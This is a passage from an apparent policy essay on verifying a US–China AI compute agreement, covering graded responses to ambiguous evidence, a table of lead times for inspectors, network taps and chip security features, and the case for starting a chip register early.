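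The two sides also need to agree on how to respond to ambiguous evidence. A hash mismatch may result from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray, as Cankaya points out. Baker and colleagues list increasingly drastic responses: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive monitoring, a temporary pause and partial penalties. Without such a list, a government would have to choose between ignoring an alarm and accusing its rival of breaking the treaty.

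### What has to start before an agreement

| Preparation | Lead time |
|---|---|
| Inspectors, cameras and whistleblower programmes | Short, once states agree to them |
| Network taps and other devices added to existing data centres | Weeks or months to install, after the design has passed testing |
| Plan A's verification technology | One to two years of development |
| Verification of general rules on data-centre computing | A few years, perhaps five |
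| Trustworthy security features in chips | Years for new chips, longer to replace the old ones |

The installation time is a target set by Cankaya, who also aims for a cost below 10 percent of that of the monitored hardware. Nobody has yet met either target at full scale. The estimate of one to two years comes from a news summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). Harack and colleagues allow more time, probably because they assume rapid software progress, training across many sites and military secrets inside the data centres. A five-year programme that began in January 2027 would finish about three years after the agreement in Plan A's scenario.

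AI may speed up the engineering of monitoring devices, but it is less likely to shorten the time governments need to trust them. Before either government relies on a device, its own experts will want to spend months trying to break it. Manufacturers would then have to produce the devices in large numbers, up to one per chip if inspectors wanted the smallest margins of error.

The chip register is the most urgent preparation, because inspectors may never find chips that were sold without a record. A government can begin by registering the chips made, sold or installed on its territory. It can also pay for more teams to attack the prototypes. Britain or Canada could offer a working data centre for the first full-scale trial without waiting for an agreement between the United States and China.
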